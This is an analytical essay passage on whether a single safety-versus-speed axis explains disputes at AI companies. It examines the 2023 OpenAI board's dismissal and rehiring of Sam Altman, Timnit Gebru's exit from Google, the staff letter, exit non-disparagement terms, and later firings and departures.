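A single scale puts the two groups in the top row together. Shear thinks they are very far apart, because techno-optimists want to go fast and assume nothing terrible will happen, while the original accelerationists expected something like a machine god and welcomed it. By his account, the accelerationists have more in common with Yudkowsky, who began as one of them. Both expect AI that improves itself without any obvious limit, but they disagree about whether it would be bad if humanity disappeared. Techno-optimists likewise share their picture of AI with the critics who want to regulate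 it like social media. So people who agree on policy today may disagree once the evidence changes. A techno-optimist who sees a model break into another company's systems could switch sides, whereas an original accelerationist would not be surprised.

Shear would move from the top row of the table to the bottom row as AI advances, without changing his mind. He thought AI could well kill everyone if people built it wrongly, but in December 2023 he didn't favour a slowdown because the technology wasn't close enough to human level for people to learn much from a pause. In Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), he said the pause should come right around when AI approaches human intelligence, so that engineers could study the problem with the best tools.

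### What one scale could still do

A defender of the single axis can accept all of this and still keep it. School marks combine ability, effort and luck, yet they predict later marks reasonably well because pupils who have one advantage often have the others. Answers about danger, unilateral restraint and resignation might likewise go together often enough for one number to represent all three. Shear's table also partly supports this view. It describes the public argument, and hardly anyone at a frontier lab belongs in its left-hand column, since people who thought AI an ordinary technology would not sign statements about automating research beyond human control. That leaves mainly the choice between the two rows, which looks a lot like caution against speed. This is a fair point, although Coxon's remark about OpenAI staff who haven't taken in the stakes suggests that the column isn't completely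 empty.

To show that the scale works, researchers would need evidence such as an anonymous survey of a lab's whole staff, taken before the next dispute. Staff would answer three yes-or-no questions: Should governments build the means to slow AI down? Should this company slow down even if its rivals do not? Would you resign if it refused? Saying yes to each question takes more caution than saying yes to the one before. If a single scale explains the answers, nearly everyone should therefore fall into four of the eight possible patterns: no to everything, yes only to the government question, yes to everything except resigning, and yes to all three.

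Some of the known evidence fits this pattern. Coxon and Robinson both signed the petition before they resigned, and an employee who stays at Anthropic while wondering whether it should stop is one step short of them. But Coxon may have skipped a step. He resigned and asked for agreements and possibly a ban, but he didn't ask Anthropic to slow down by itself. If he would answer no to the company question, he doesn't fit any of the four patterns. One such person would mean little, but if a quarter of the staff answered that way, the scale would obscure a disagreement about whether restraint by one company does any good.

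The survey would also need to predict what people do next more accurately than a guess that everyone stays. With more than 500 Anthropic signers on the first day of the petition, that guess is hard to beat. The survey would have a better chance in a boardroom, where every director has to choose a side. But the scale can predict their choices only if their positions on it differ. Shear, who negotiated between Altman and OpenAI's board in November 2023, told Mercury that he saw no significant difference between them about the danger or the timing of advanced AI.

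## Candour and fair process: why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

If Altman and OpenAI's directors held similar views about the danger of AI, as Shear believed, something else must have divided them. In a statement published the day they dismissed him, 17 November 2023, the directors wrote that his lack of candour had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023).

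Candour here means giving directors, and others entitled to know, the information they need for their duties. A chief executive can fall short of it without saying anything false, for example by not telling the board that a product is about to launch. Process legitimacy means that the people affected by a decision accept that the right people made it, on honest information and under known rules. Neither depends on whether people like the result. An employee who wanted Altman to stay, for example, might still have accepted that the board was entitled to remove him.

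The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker did much to show that people judge a procedure separately from its result. In one experiment described in *Procedural Justice* (1975), students played a business game that led to an accusation of spying and then a trial. In some trials each side had its own advocate to choose and present evidence, while in others a single investigator did this for the court. Participants were more satisfied when they had their own advocate, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want some control over how their case reaches the judge, even when the judge makes the decision. This is a reason to ask separately whether Altman had been honest with the board and whether the board was fair to him, although a student game can't show how strong the preference is among executives with fortunes at stake.

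### From the first complaints to Altman's return

Murati put her complaints in writing more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from a document of 30 September 2022 that she had apparently shared with Altman. In it, she complained of "constant panic" over projects and goals, and of an approach she summed up as "do-everything and do it fast". She also asked Altman to bring his worries to her directly instead of letting her hear about them from others.

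Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who joined the board in 2021, says the directors learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She says Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for such things, so the directors took years to decide they could not believe him.

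Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He said under oath in October 2025 that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Departures from the board gave him that majority. He took his concerns to Toner and discussed them with the other two independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

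In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, partly because Anthropic had held back a model to avoid feeding a race. Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him.

Sutskever answered the request for screenshots with a 52-page memo about Altman, which he sent to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He also sent them a similar memo about Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. Sutskever testified that he did not show Altman the first memo because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

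On 16 November Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The next day Sutskever told Altman, who was in Las Vegas, that he was fired in a video call. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) ("How did the CEO dismissed for 'lack of trust' return to the board?"), which retells the story from Hao's book.

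The directors were relying on Murati to lead the company, and she did not back them. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief unless the board could legitimize its decision, and that Murati did not seem to realize her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Murati says she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return, and the directors chose Shear to replace her. Most of the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and on 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed.

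### What the witnesses said

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had held this view at the time and had thought Altman should be dismissed. He confirmed the charge again in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

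Much of that evidence was second-hand. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. The memo also repeated a story that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had heard from Brad Lightcap and passed on to Sutskever. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't check Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him, because he fully believed what Murati told him. He now says the episode taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". So where the memo agrees with Murati's testimony, it often isn't independent confirmation, because she was its source.

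The directors also had first-hand experience of Altman's conduct. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Newsday (2026) reports. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also said that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had objected to not being told about ChatGPT before its launch. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but she agrees with Toner on this point.

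A similar complaint dates from 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. According to 中国企业家杂志, some members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI concluded after the deal that Microsoft had obtained more access to the company's technology than Altman had told them. Because different people made much the same accusation four years before the dismissal, it is harder to argue that Sutskever and Murati persuaded each other of it.

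Murati's testimony fits the one-axis reading especially poorly. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she described her criticism as "completely management related". According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also said that her problem with Altman was "Sam creating chaos" by telling one person one thing and the next something completely different, not safety. Kahn's sources name her among those who refused Sutskever's team more computing power, yet she became Sutskever's main source against Altman.

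Altman denies being dishonest and told the jury that he considers himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman and predicted that history would find him no more flawed than anyone else. Some of the charges allow a milder interpretation. Asked what lie Altman had told about Jakub Pachocki, then OpenAI's research director, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager who hates conflict and agrees with whoever is in the room might do the same without planning to deceive anyone. Either way, directors who cannot rely on what they are told have a serious problem.

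### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development.

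The review's finding is the most direct evidence against the one-axis reading, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the conclusions against the interviews. The committee reported to a board that had been formed as part of Altman's return, and Altman rejoined that board when the review ended. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what had really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, said the investigation "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

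OpenAI also had an interest in this finding, because customers and regulators would worry much more about a company whose board had removed its chief executive over a dangerous product than about one whose directors had fallen out with him. The wording leaves open the possibility that a director had no complaint about any existing product or the current pace, but still feared that the board would be unable to supervise a more dangerous system later.

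The lawyers concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in public and had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner, who lost her board seat and had no reason to favour OpenAI, gives much the same explanation for the dismissal as the lawyers. She denies that a technical advance had frightened the board.

Toner may prefer this account because "he lied to us" is easier to defend than "we were afraid of progress". Documents written before the dismissal are therefore better evidence than later statements. Murati's 2022 list is about panic, shifting priorities and people going behind her back. The headings from Sutskever's memo that lawyers read out at his deposition concern lying, retaliation and pitting people against each other. None of them is about the pace of AI development, though one concerns a safety review.

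### A lie about a safety review

OpenAI has a deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the review anyway. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, and his questioners identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. He said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

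Other alleged deceptions also concerned safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

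Changing one fact at a time can help show whether such a dispute is about safety, honesty or both. Suppose Altman had told Murati that the lawyers wanted a review but that he had decided to skip it. Nobody would have lied, and the argument would have been only about caution and speed, so people who favoured speed could have taken his side.

Murati testified under oath that Altman's statement was false but that the model was reviewed before release. She had still learned that she needed to check his statements with a second person. A colleague who wanted to launch as soon as possible would have had the same complaint, perhaps a stronger one, since checking takes time. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at $1,500 an hour, made a related point about boards. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that GPT-4 Turbo had gone out without a review and that Altman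 had falsely said it needed none. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. If GPT-4 Turbo is the model Murati meant, her testimony contradicts the assumption that it wasn't reviewed, but Schizer's answer applies equally well to the false statement.

The episode was therefore about both safety and honesty. The false statement concerned safety, but the dishonesty was a separate wrong that people could object to whatever their views on safety. The dishonesty matters more for explaining who would take which side, because it gave people who favoured caution and people who favoured speed the same grievance.

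The one-axis reading could explain some of this dishonesty. Safety reviews take time, so a chief executive who wants to move fast has a motive to say that a review is finished or unnecessary. That could explain the three episodes about reviews, and perhaps the silence before ChatGPT's launch. It doesn't explain the conflicting promises to Sutskever and Pachocki or two other deceptions, none of which would have sped up a launch. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. McCauley also testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

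### The directors' duty to a safety mission

A better argument for the one-axis reading starts from the board's purpose. OpenAI's directors had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and people who think such a system could be catastrophic will forgive fewer lies from the person building it. McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". During the weekend of negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". In The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that AI companies' self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

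Sutskever's deposition contains two more pieces of evidence on this side. He recalled that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission, and that Toner replied that it would be consistent. He also testified that the directors and Anthropic's leaders briefly discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He said that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. According to Mowshowitz, who finds her highly credible, Toner disputes this account of the merger talks and says that they had nothing to do with the rest of the events. If Sutskever is right, the directors' willingness to consider handing the company to the rival best known for caution supports this side. But they had also just dismissed their chief executive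 and urgently needed somebody competent to run the company.

All this is good evidence that the mission made dishonesty more serious in the directors' eyes, but weaker evidence that they and Altman disagreed about speed. An airline's board will dismiss a chief executive over false maintenance records sooner than a furniture company's board would over a false stock count, but this doesn't mean the airline's directors and chief executive disagree about how fast the planes should fly. Similarly, a shared belief that AI is dangerous can explain why OpenAI's directors reacted so strongly without explaining why Altman was on the other side of the dispute.

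### The board's own process

Murati believed that Altman had deceived people, but she also testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". On the safety-speed axis, she seems to change sides within a few days, from helping the directors' case to undoing their decision. If she wanted honesty and orderly decisions, though, she had reason to object first to Altman's conduct and then to the board's.

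The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the process they followed was weak. In their announcement they described a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale's lawyers found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever himself later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and others, but he does not know whether they did.

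The board acted in secret because a hearing would have warned Altman, and Sutskever expected him to use the warning to make the matter go away. That fear was reasonable if Toner is right that Altman had already lied to try to get her off the board. The students in Thibaut and Walker's experiments could present their case but couldn't remove the judge, whereas Altman had powerful investors and a loyal staff, so a fair hearing might have left the board unable to decide anything.

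That doesn't excuse the directors' silence after the vote, when secrecy no longer protected the decision. They could have told employees what they had learned. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissal would have succeeded if they had been open from the start and otherwise competent. That is impossible to prove, and being open would have required Murati's cooperation. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed. A full explanation would probably have exposed Murati as a source, and by then she was trying to bring Altman back.

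Murati's stated reason was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner, less charitably, says Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Either explanation could be true even if Murati also sincerely objected to the process. So principled objections to the process explain part of the revolt against the board, but not all of it.

### The dismissal against the four tests

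The one-axis reading does modestly well on the prior-views test. Of the six directors, Sutskever co-led a safety team, Toner had just praised Anthropic's restraint, and McCauley worried about the rising stakes. All three voted to dismiss Altman. Altman and Brockman, who wanted to learn about safety through early release, were on the other side. D'Angelo is harder to place because he ran a company that sold access to chatbots but voted with the cautious directors. The axis therefore predicts the positions of five of the six directors, or all six if D'Angelo was privately more cautious than he looked. Guessing that everyone would vote for dismissal gets four right. But a rule that people vote against a chief executive who they think has misled them does at least as well as the axis, and it also accounts for Murati's and Zilis's complaints, which the axis does not.

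The one-axis reading passes the stable-order test if Toner is placed at the cautious end, followed by Sutskever, Murati and Altman. Sutskever and Murati were on different sides over computing power for the superalignment team. Toner and Sutskever differed over Altman's return and, by Sutskever's account, over the Anthropic merger and Toner's own position. He thought her paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her from the board. None of these disputes requires two people to change places in the order. However, the same order could rank people by how much they distrusted Altman, or by how much damage to OpenAI they would accept to be rid of him, so the order alone does not show that the scale measures caution.

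The demands test counts clearly against the safety-versus-speed reading. The directors wanted accurate information and a different chief executive. They did not ask for a later launch date, more testing or a larger share of computing power for safety research. Murati was their first choice to replace Altman, recommended partly because she already led the company's product work.

On the agreement test, the evidence suggests the dispute would have survived even if both sides had agreed about pace. Shear's impression supports this, and people with no visible wish to slow down made the same complaints as the directors. Nobody offered to delay a model in return for Altman's job, so we can't know whether that would have satisfied the board. But a delay would not have addressed the startup fund or the attempt to remove Toner. On present evidence, candour explains the vote much better than speed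 does.

A scale running from trust in Altman to distrust is a poor explanation of how people acted after the board dismissed him. Sutskever and Murati both believed that he had deceived people, but within three days both had signed a letter calling for his return.

### A withdrawn paper at Google

Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 did not involve a launch or pressure to speed one up. Gebru, a computer scientist known for work showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, co-led Google's AI ethics team. That autumn she, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about ever larger language models. They discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices in text collected from the web, and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding.

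Both sides agree on the main events. Google's internal reviewers cleared the paper in October, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied with conditions for staying and said that if Google could not meet them, she would work out a date to leave. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

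Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. By her account, managers called her to a meeting at short notice and gave her the order without saying who had objected to the paper. Her manager was later allowed to read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she still could not learn who had written them. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that she had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. He treated her message as a resignation. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that their written work on diversity made no difference.

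Some of Gebru's colleagues disputed Dean's description of the rules. They said reviewers normally looked for trade secrets, not gaps in the bibliography, and researchers often submitted papers at the last minute. Both sides were complaining about process. On Dean's account, Gebru had broken the rule first, but if her colleagues are right, Google enforced a rule against her that it let others ignore.

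Google's interest in the paper could have been commercial or reputational without any wish to go faster. The paper's subtitle does ask whether language models can be too big, and Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine, so Gebru can look like a critic of speed whom a company in a hurry got rid of. This one-axis reading has some merit, because a company is more likely to take such trouble over a paper about its own business. But withdrawing the paper would not have sped up any model's release, and Google did not offer the general public a chatbot of this kind until 2023.

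Gebru's earlier work makes her criticism of the models unsurprising, but that work was about who suffers from biased systems, not the pace of AI development. Her manager, Samy Bengio, also fits the prior-views test poorly, because he publicly stood by her although his own research had helped advance neural networks. The demands were about procedure. Gebru wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and how, and well over a thousand Google employees signed a letter calling on managers to explain their decision. Dean was defending a review period. The stable-order test gives no result because no well-documented second dispute shows which sides the same people took.

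On the agreement test, Gebru and Dean could easily have shared a view about how fast language models should grow and still fallen out over anonymous criticisms that she could hear but not read. A better process might not have satisfied her. If Google had named the reviewers, given her their reasons in writing and still ordered her to withdraw the paper, she might have left anyway, over a company's right to suppress research that could hurt its business. But she had offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more transparent procedure for future work, so she was willing to give up much of what she wanted on the paper in return for a process she could accept.

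## Loyalty to leaders, colleagues and the company

Loyalty here means an attachment to a leader, colleagues or a company that affects which side a person takes, independently of the merits of the issue. It may explain why Sutskever and Murati called for Altman's return after supplying evidence against him.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of loyalty in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members can leave (which he called exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries. This competition did not force the railway to improve because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest if they had stayed, switched to lorries.

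Hirschman argued that loyal members put up with more before they leave an organization. While they stay, they have a reason to complain, so loyalty can increase criticism from inside. Managers take the complaints more seriously if they believe the person might eventually leave. Hirschman also saw that some people can't fully leave, because what the organization does will affect them wherever they are. Its decline can give these people a reason to stay, since things might get worse without them. This may help explain why some of the people most frightened of AI, such as Hubinger, are slow to resign from the companies building it.

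An employee can be loyal to a person, to colleagues, to a mission or to an employer. Financial interest is separate from all four, although it can lead to the same behaviour. For example, someone who feels no loyalty to the company may still stay until her shares vest (until she has earned the right to keep them).

### The letter of November 2023

The staff letter reached OpenAI's directors on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after they dismissed Altman. Its signers called OpenAI "the company we work for and cherish" and wrote that the directors' conduct had shown they lacked the competence to oversee it. They also wrote that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They warned that they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman, and that they would do so "imminently" unless the directors reinstated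 both men, appointed two new independent directors and all resigned. The signers mentioned safety once, among OpenAI's achievements, and did not ask for AI development to go faster or slower.

About 500 employees had signed when the journalist Kara Swisher published the letter that morning. Within roughly a day, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed.

The threat was believable because employees now risked little by leaving. Microsoft had announced overnight that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and the signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised to match their pay.

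Many employees also had money at stake in Altman's return. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. A mass resignation could have ruined the sale, which went ahead on similar terms after Altman came back. If money was the main motive, staff who had joined too recently to sell shares should have signed less often. But more than nine in ten employees signed, so any such difference would be hard to detect.

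People's decisions to sign also depended on one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot alone, the second will riot if one other person does, the third if two do, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 riot. But if the second person needs two others to riot instead of one, only the first person riots, even though the crowd's views have hardly changed. Similarly, 700 signatures could come from a few people who felt strongly and many others who didn't want to be the last holdout on their team.

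That December, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disputed the claim about pressure, arguing that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning, too quickly for pressure to be the reason. The speed is weak evidence against pressure, because a crowd in Granovetter's model can also grow quickly once the first few people join.

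### Why people signed

Signers who have explained their decision give different reasons. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, feared that the staff would end up at Microsoft. Murati feared that OpenAI would collapse. Sutskever wanted to save the company, and on the day the letter appeared he posted that he would do everything he could to "reunite the company". Leike, who left in protest six months later, publicly called on the board to resign.

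These motives would have led to different choices if events had pulled them apart:

| Main attachment | What the person wants most | A choice that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | To keep working for him | Follows him to Microsoft even if most colleagues stay |
| Colleagues | To keep the team together | Goes wherever most of the team goes |
| The mission | Advanced AI that benefits everyone | Backs whichever leader and company seem likeliest to achieve it |
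| OpenAI as an employer | The company's survival | Turns down Microsoft and accepts a new chief executive |
| Money, which is not a loyalty | A good price for the shares | Accepts any outcome that rescues the sale |

By signing the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, employees could support him, keep the team together, save OpenAI and probably rescue the share sale. Many thought his return would serve the mission as well. Because he came back within days, nobody had to choose between these aims. Sutskever's reason for signing fits attachment to OpenAI better than attachment to Altman, whom he had just voted to dismiss.

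Campbell's reason is the hardest to explain with a single axis. If she expected Microsoft to take less care than a company under a nonprofit board, caution would have been her reason for signing. An employee who wanted to build AI as fast as possible could have signed the same letter to get Altman back in charge. Microsoft had also hired Altman by that Monday, so the choice was no longer between him and a slower OpenAI. A cautious employee might reasonably have preferred Altman under some sort of board to Altman at Microsoft with most of OpenAI's staff and no nonprofit above him.

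A defender of the one-axis reading could look instead at the people who refused. Suppose 700 of 770 employees signed, so that guessing that everyone signed is wrong about 70 people. Suppose also that 30 of the 770 worked on the long-term safety of AI, close to Kokotajlo's figure for everyone who had done so, and that the one-axis reading predicts that these 30 refused and everybody else signed. If all 30 refused, the prediction is wrong about only 40 people. If 15 refused, it is wrong about the 15 who signed and about 55 refusers elsewhere, or 70 people again. So more than half of the safety researchers would have to have refused for the axis to predict better than guessing that everyone signed. Campbell's signature and Leike's statement make this look unlikely, though they are evidence about only two people.

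### The price of criticism

A resignation can combine exit and voice if the person who leaves explains why in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged this. That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had just resigned, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

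Altman responded that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents containing such terms and bearing Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Either way, employees deciding whether to speak had no assurance that OpenAI would never use its power to take back their equity.

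Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return. In July it told a group of senators that it had voided these provisions for all current and former staff, and pointed to an anonymous hotline opened that March and a handbook that let employees report to any government agency. In a letter to Altman, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with someone's employment contract. The answer mattered because OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that some agreements required the company's consent before staff could give confidential information to federal authorities. They said the agreements also made staff give up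 payments that Congress had intended as a reward for reporting.

Secrecy terms of this kind don't follow the safety-speed axis very well. In July 2024 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company, which had a reputation for caution, had sometimes included non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements too. He wrote that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Losing vested equity was a harsher penalty than anything he described.

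Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what they thought of the company. Praise from that period is suspect too, because former employees bound by the agreement could praise OpenAI but not criticize it.

Comparing criticism before and after OpenAI lifted the contracts gives a rough test of whether they had kept many critics quiet. Criticism did increase in June, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism. But OpenAI had also just dissolved the superalignment team, which gave people something new to criticize, so the contracts don't fully explain why there was less criticism before.

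### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

Companies sometimes dismiss people they believe have broken trust. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. The reporters described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and said the firings were among the first staff changes to become public since Altman had rejoined the board that March. Their source did not make clear what either man had allegedly leaked.

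Zvi Mowshowitz recounts Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*. Before the alleged leak, Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter in 2023. He had also written a memo about what he considered OpenAI's terrible cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to fire him. He says the leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company lawyer had asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

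That July, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the security incident and told its board about it before he joined. Izmailov has said much less in public, and OpenAI has not described what he supposedly shared, so it is hard to conclude much from his dismissal.

If the lawyer asked those questions, OpenAI was worried about loyalty in the ordinary sense. But the account comes from Aschenbrenner, who had a reason to present his dismissal as political. And a company that suspects a leak might ask about divided loyalties without having decided to punish anyone for them.

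Aschenbrenner's views on pace are hard to place on the safety-speed axis. In his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted superintelligence within the decade and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better and expected the government eventually to take charge of AI development. Tighter security is a precaution, but he wanted it mainly because a rival could steal America's lead. Someone at the fast end of the axis could have written the same security memo, so the axis does little to explain it.

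### Zoph leaves Thinking Machines

Barret Zoph left OpenAI in late 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines, Murati's company, where he was chief technology officer. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

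Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Sources close to Thinking Machines alleged to Wired that he had shared confidential information with rivals, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup*. A source in *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* says the company's leaders also believed he had committed serious misconduct the previous year, which had ended Murati's trust in him. The source says she fired him before she knew he was going to OpenAI.

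Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics. Zoph did not reply on the record to Kahn and Goldman. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Murati could have known that Zoph might leave without knowing where he would go, and an employer with an old grievance may act on it only when the employee is already preparing to leave. Neither account establishes whether the misconduct happened.

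Gizmodo found the story personal because Murati had helped the board that removed Altman in 2023. But personal loyalty doesn't explain the other departures well. At least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving that week, and Guy was going to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the startup's fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. Kahn and Goldman add that smaller labs may have trouble getting enough chips for research. If loyalty to Altman or OpenAI brought Zoph back, it was brief, since he left OpenAI again that June, five months after returning, as Fortune (2026) reports.

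Speed comes up only in Kahn and Goldman's suggestion that Thinking Machines, which had released just one product, may have frustrated people used to more frequent launches. That would put those people near the fast end of the safety-speed axis, but nobody in the dispute asked for more caution, so the axis cannot explain why Murati and Zoph took opposite sides.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

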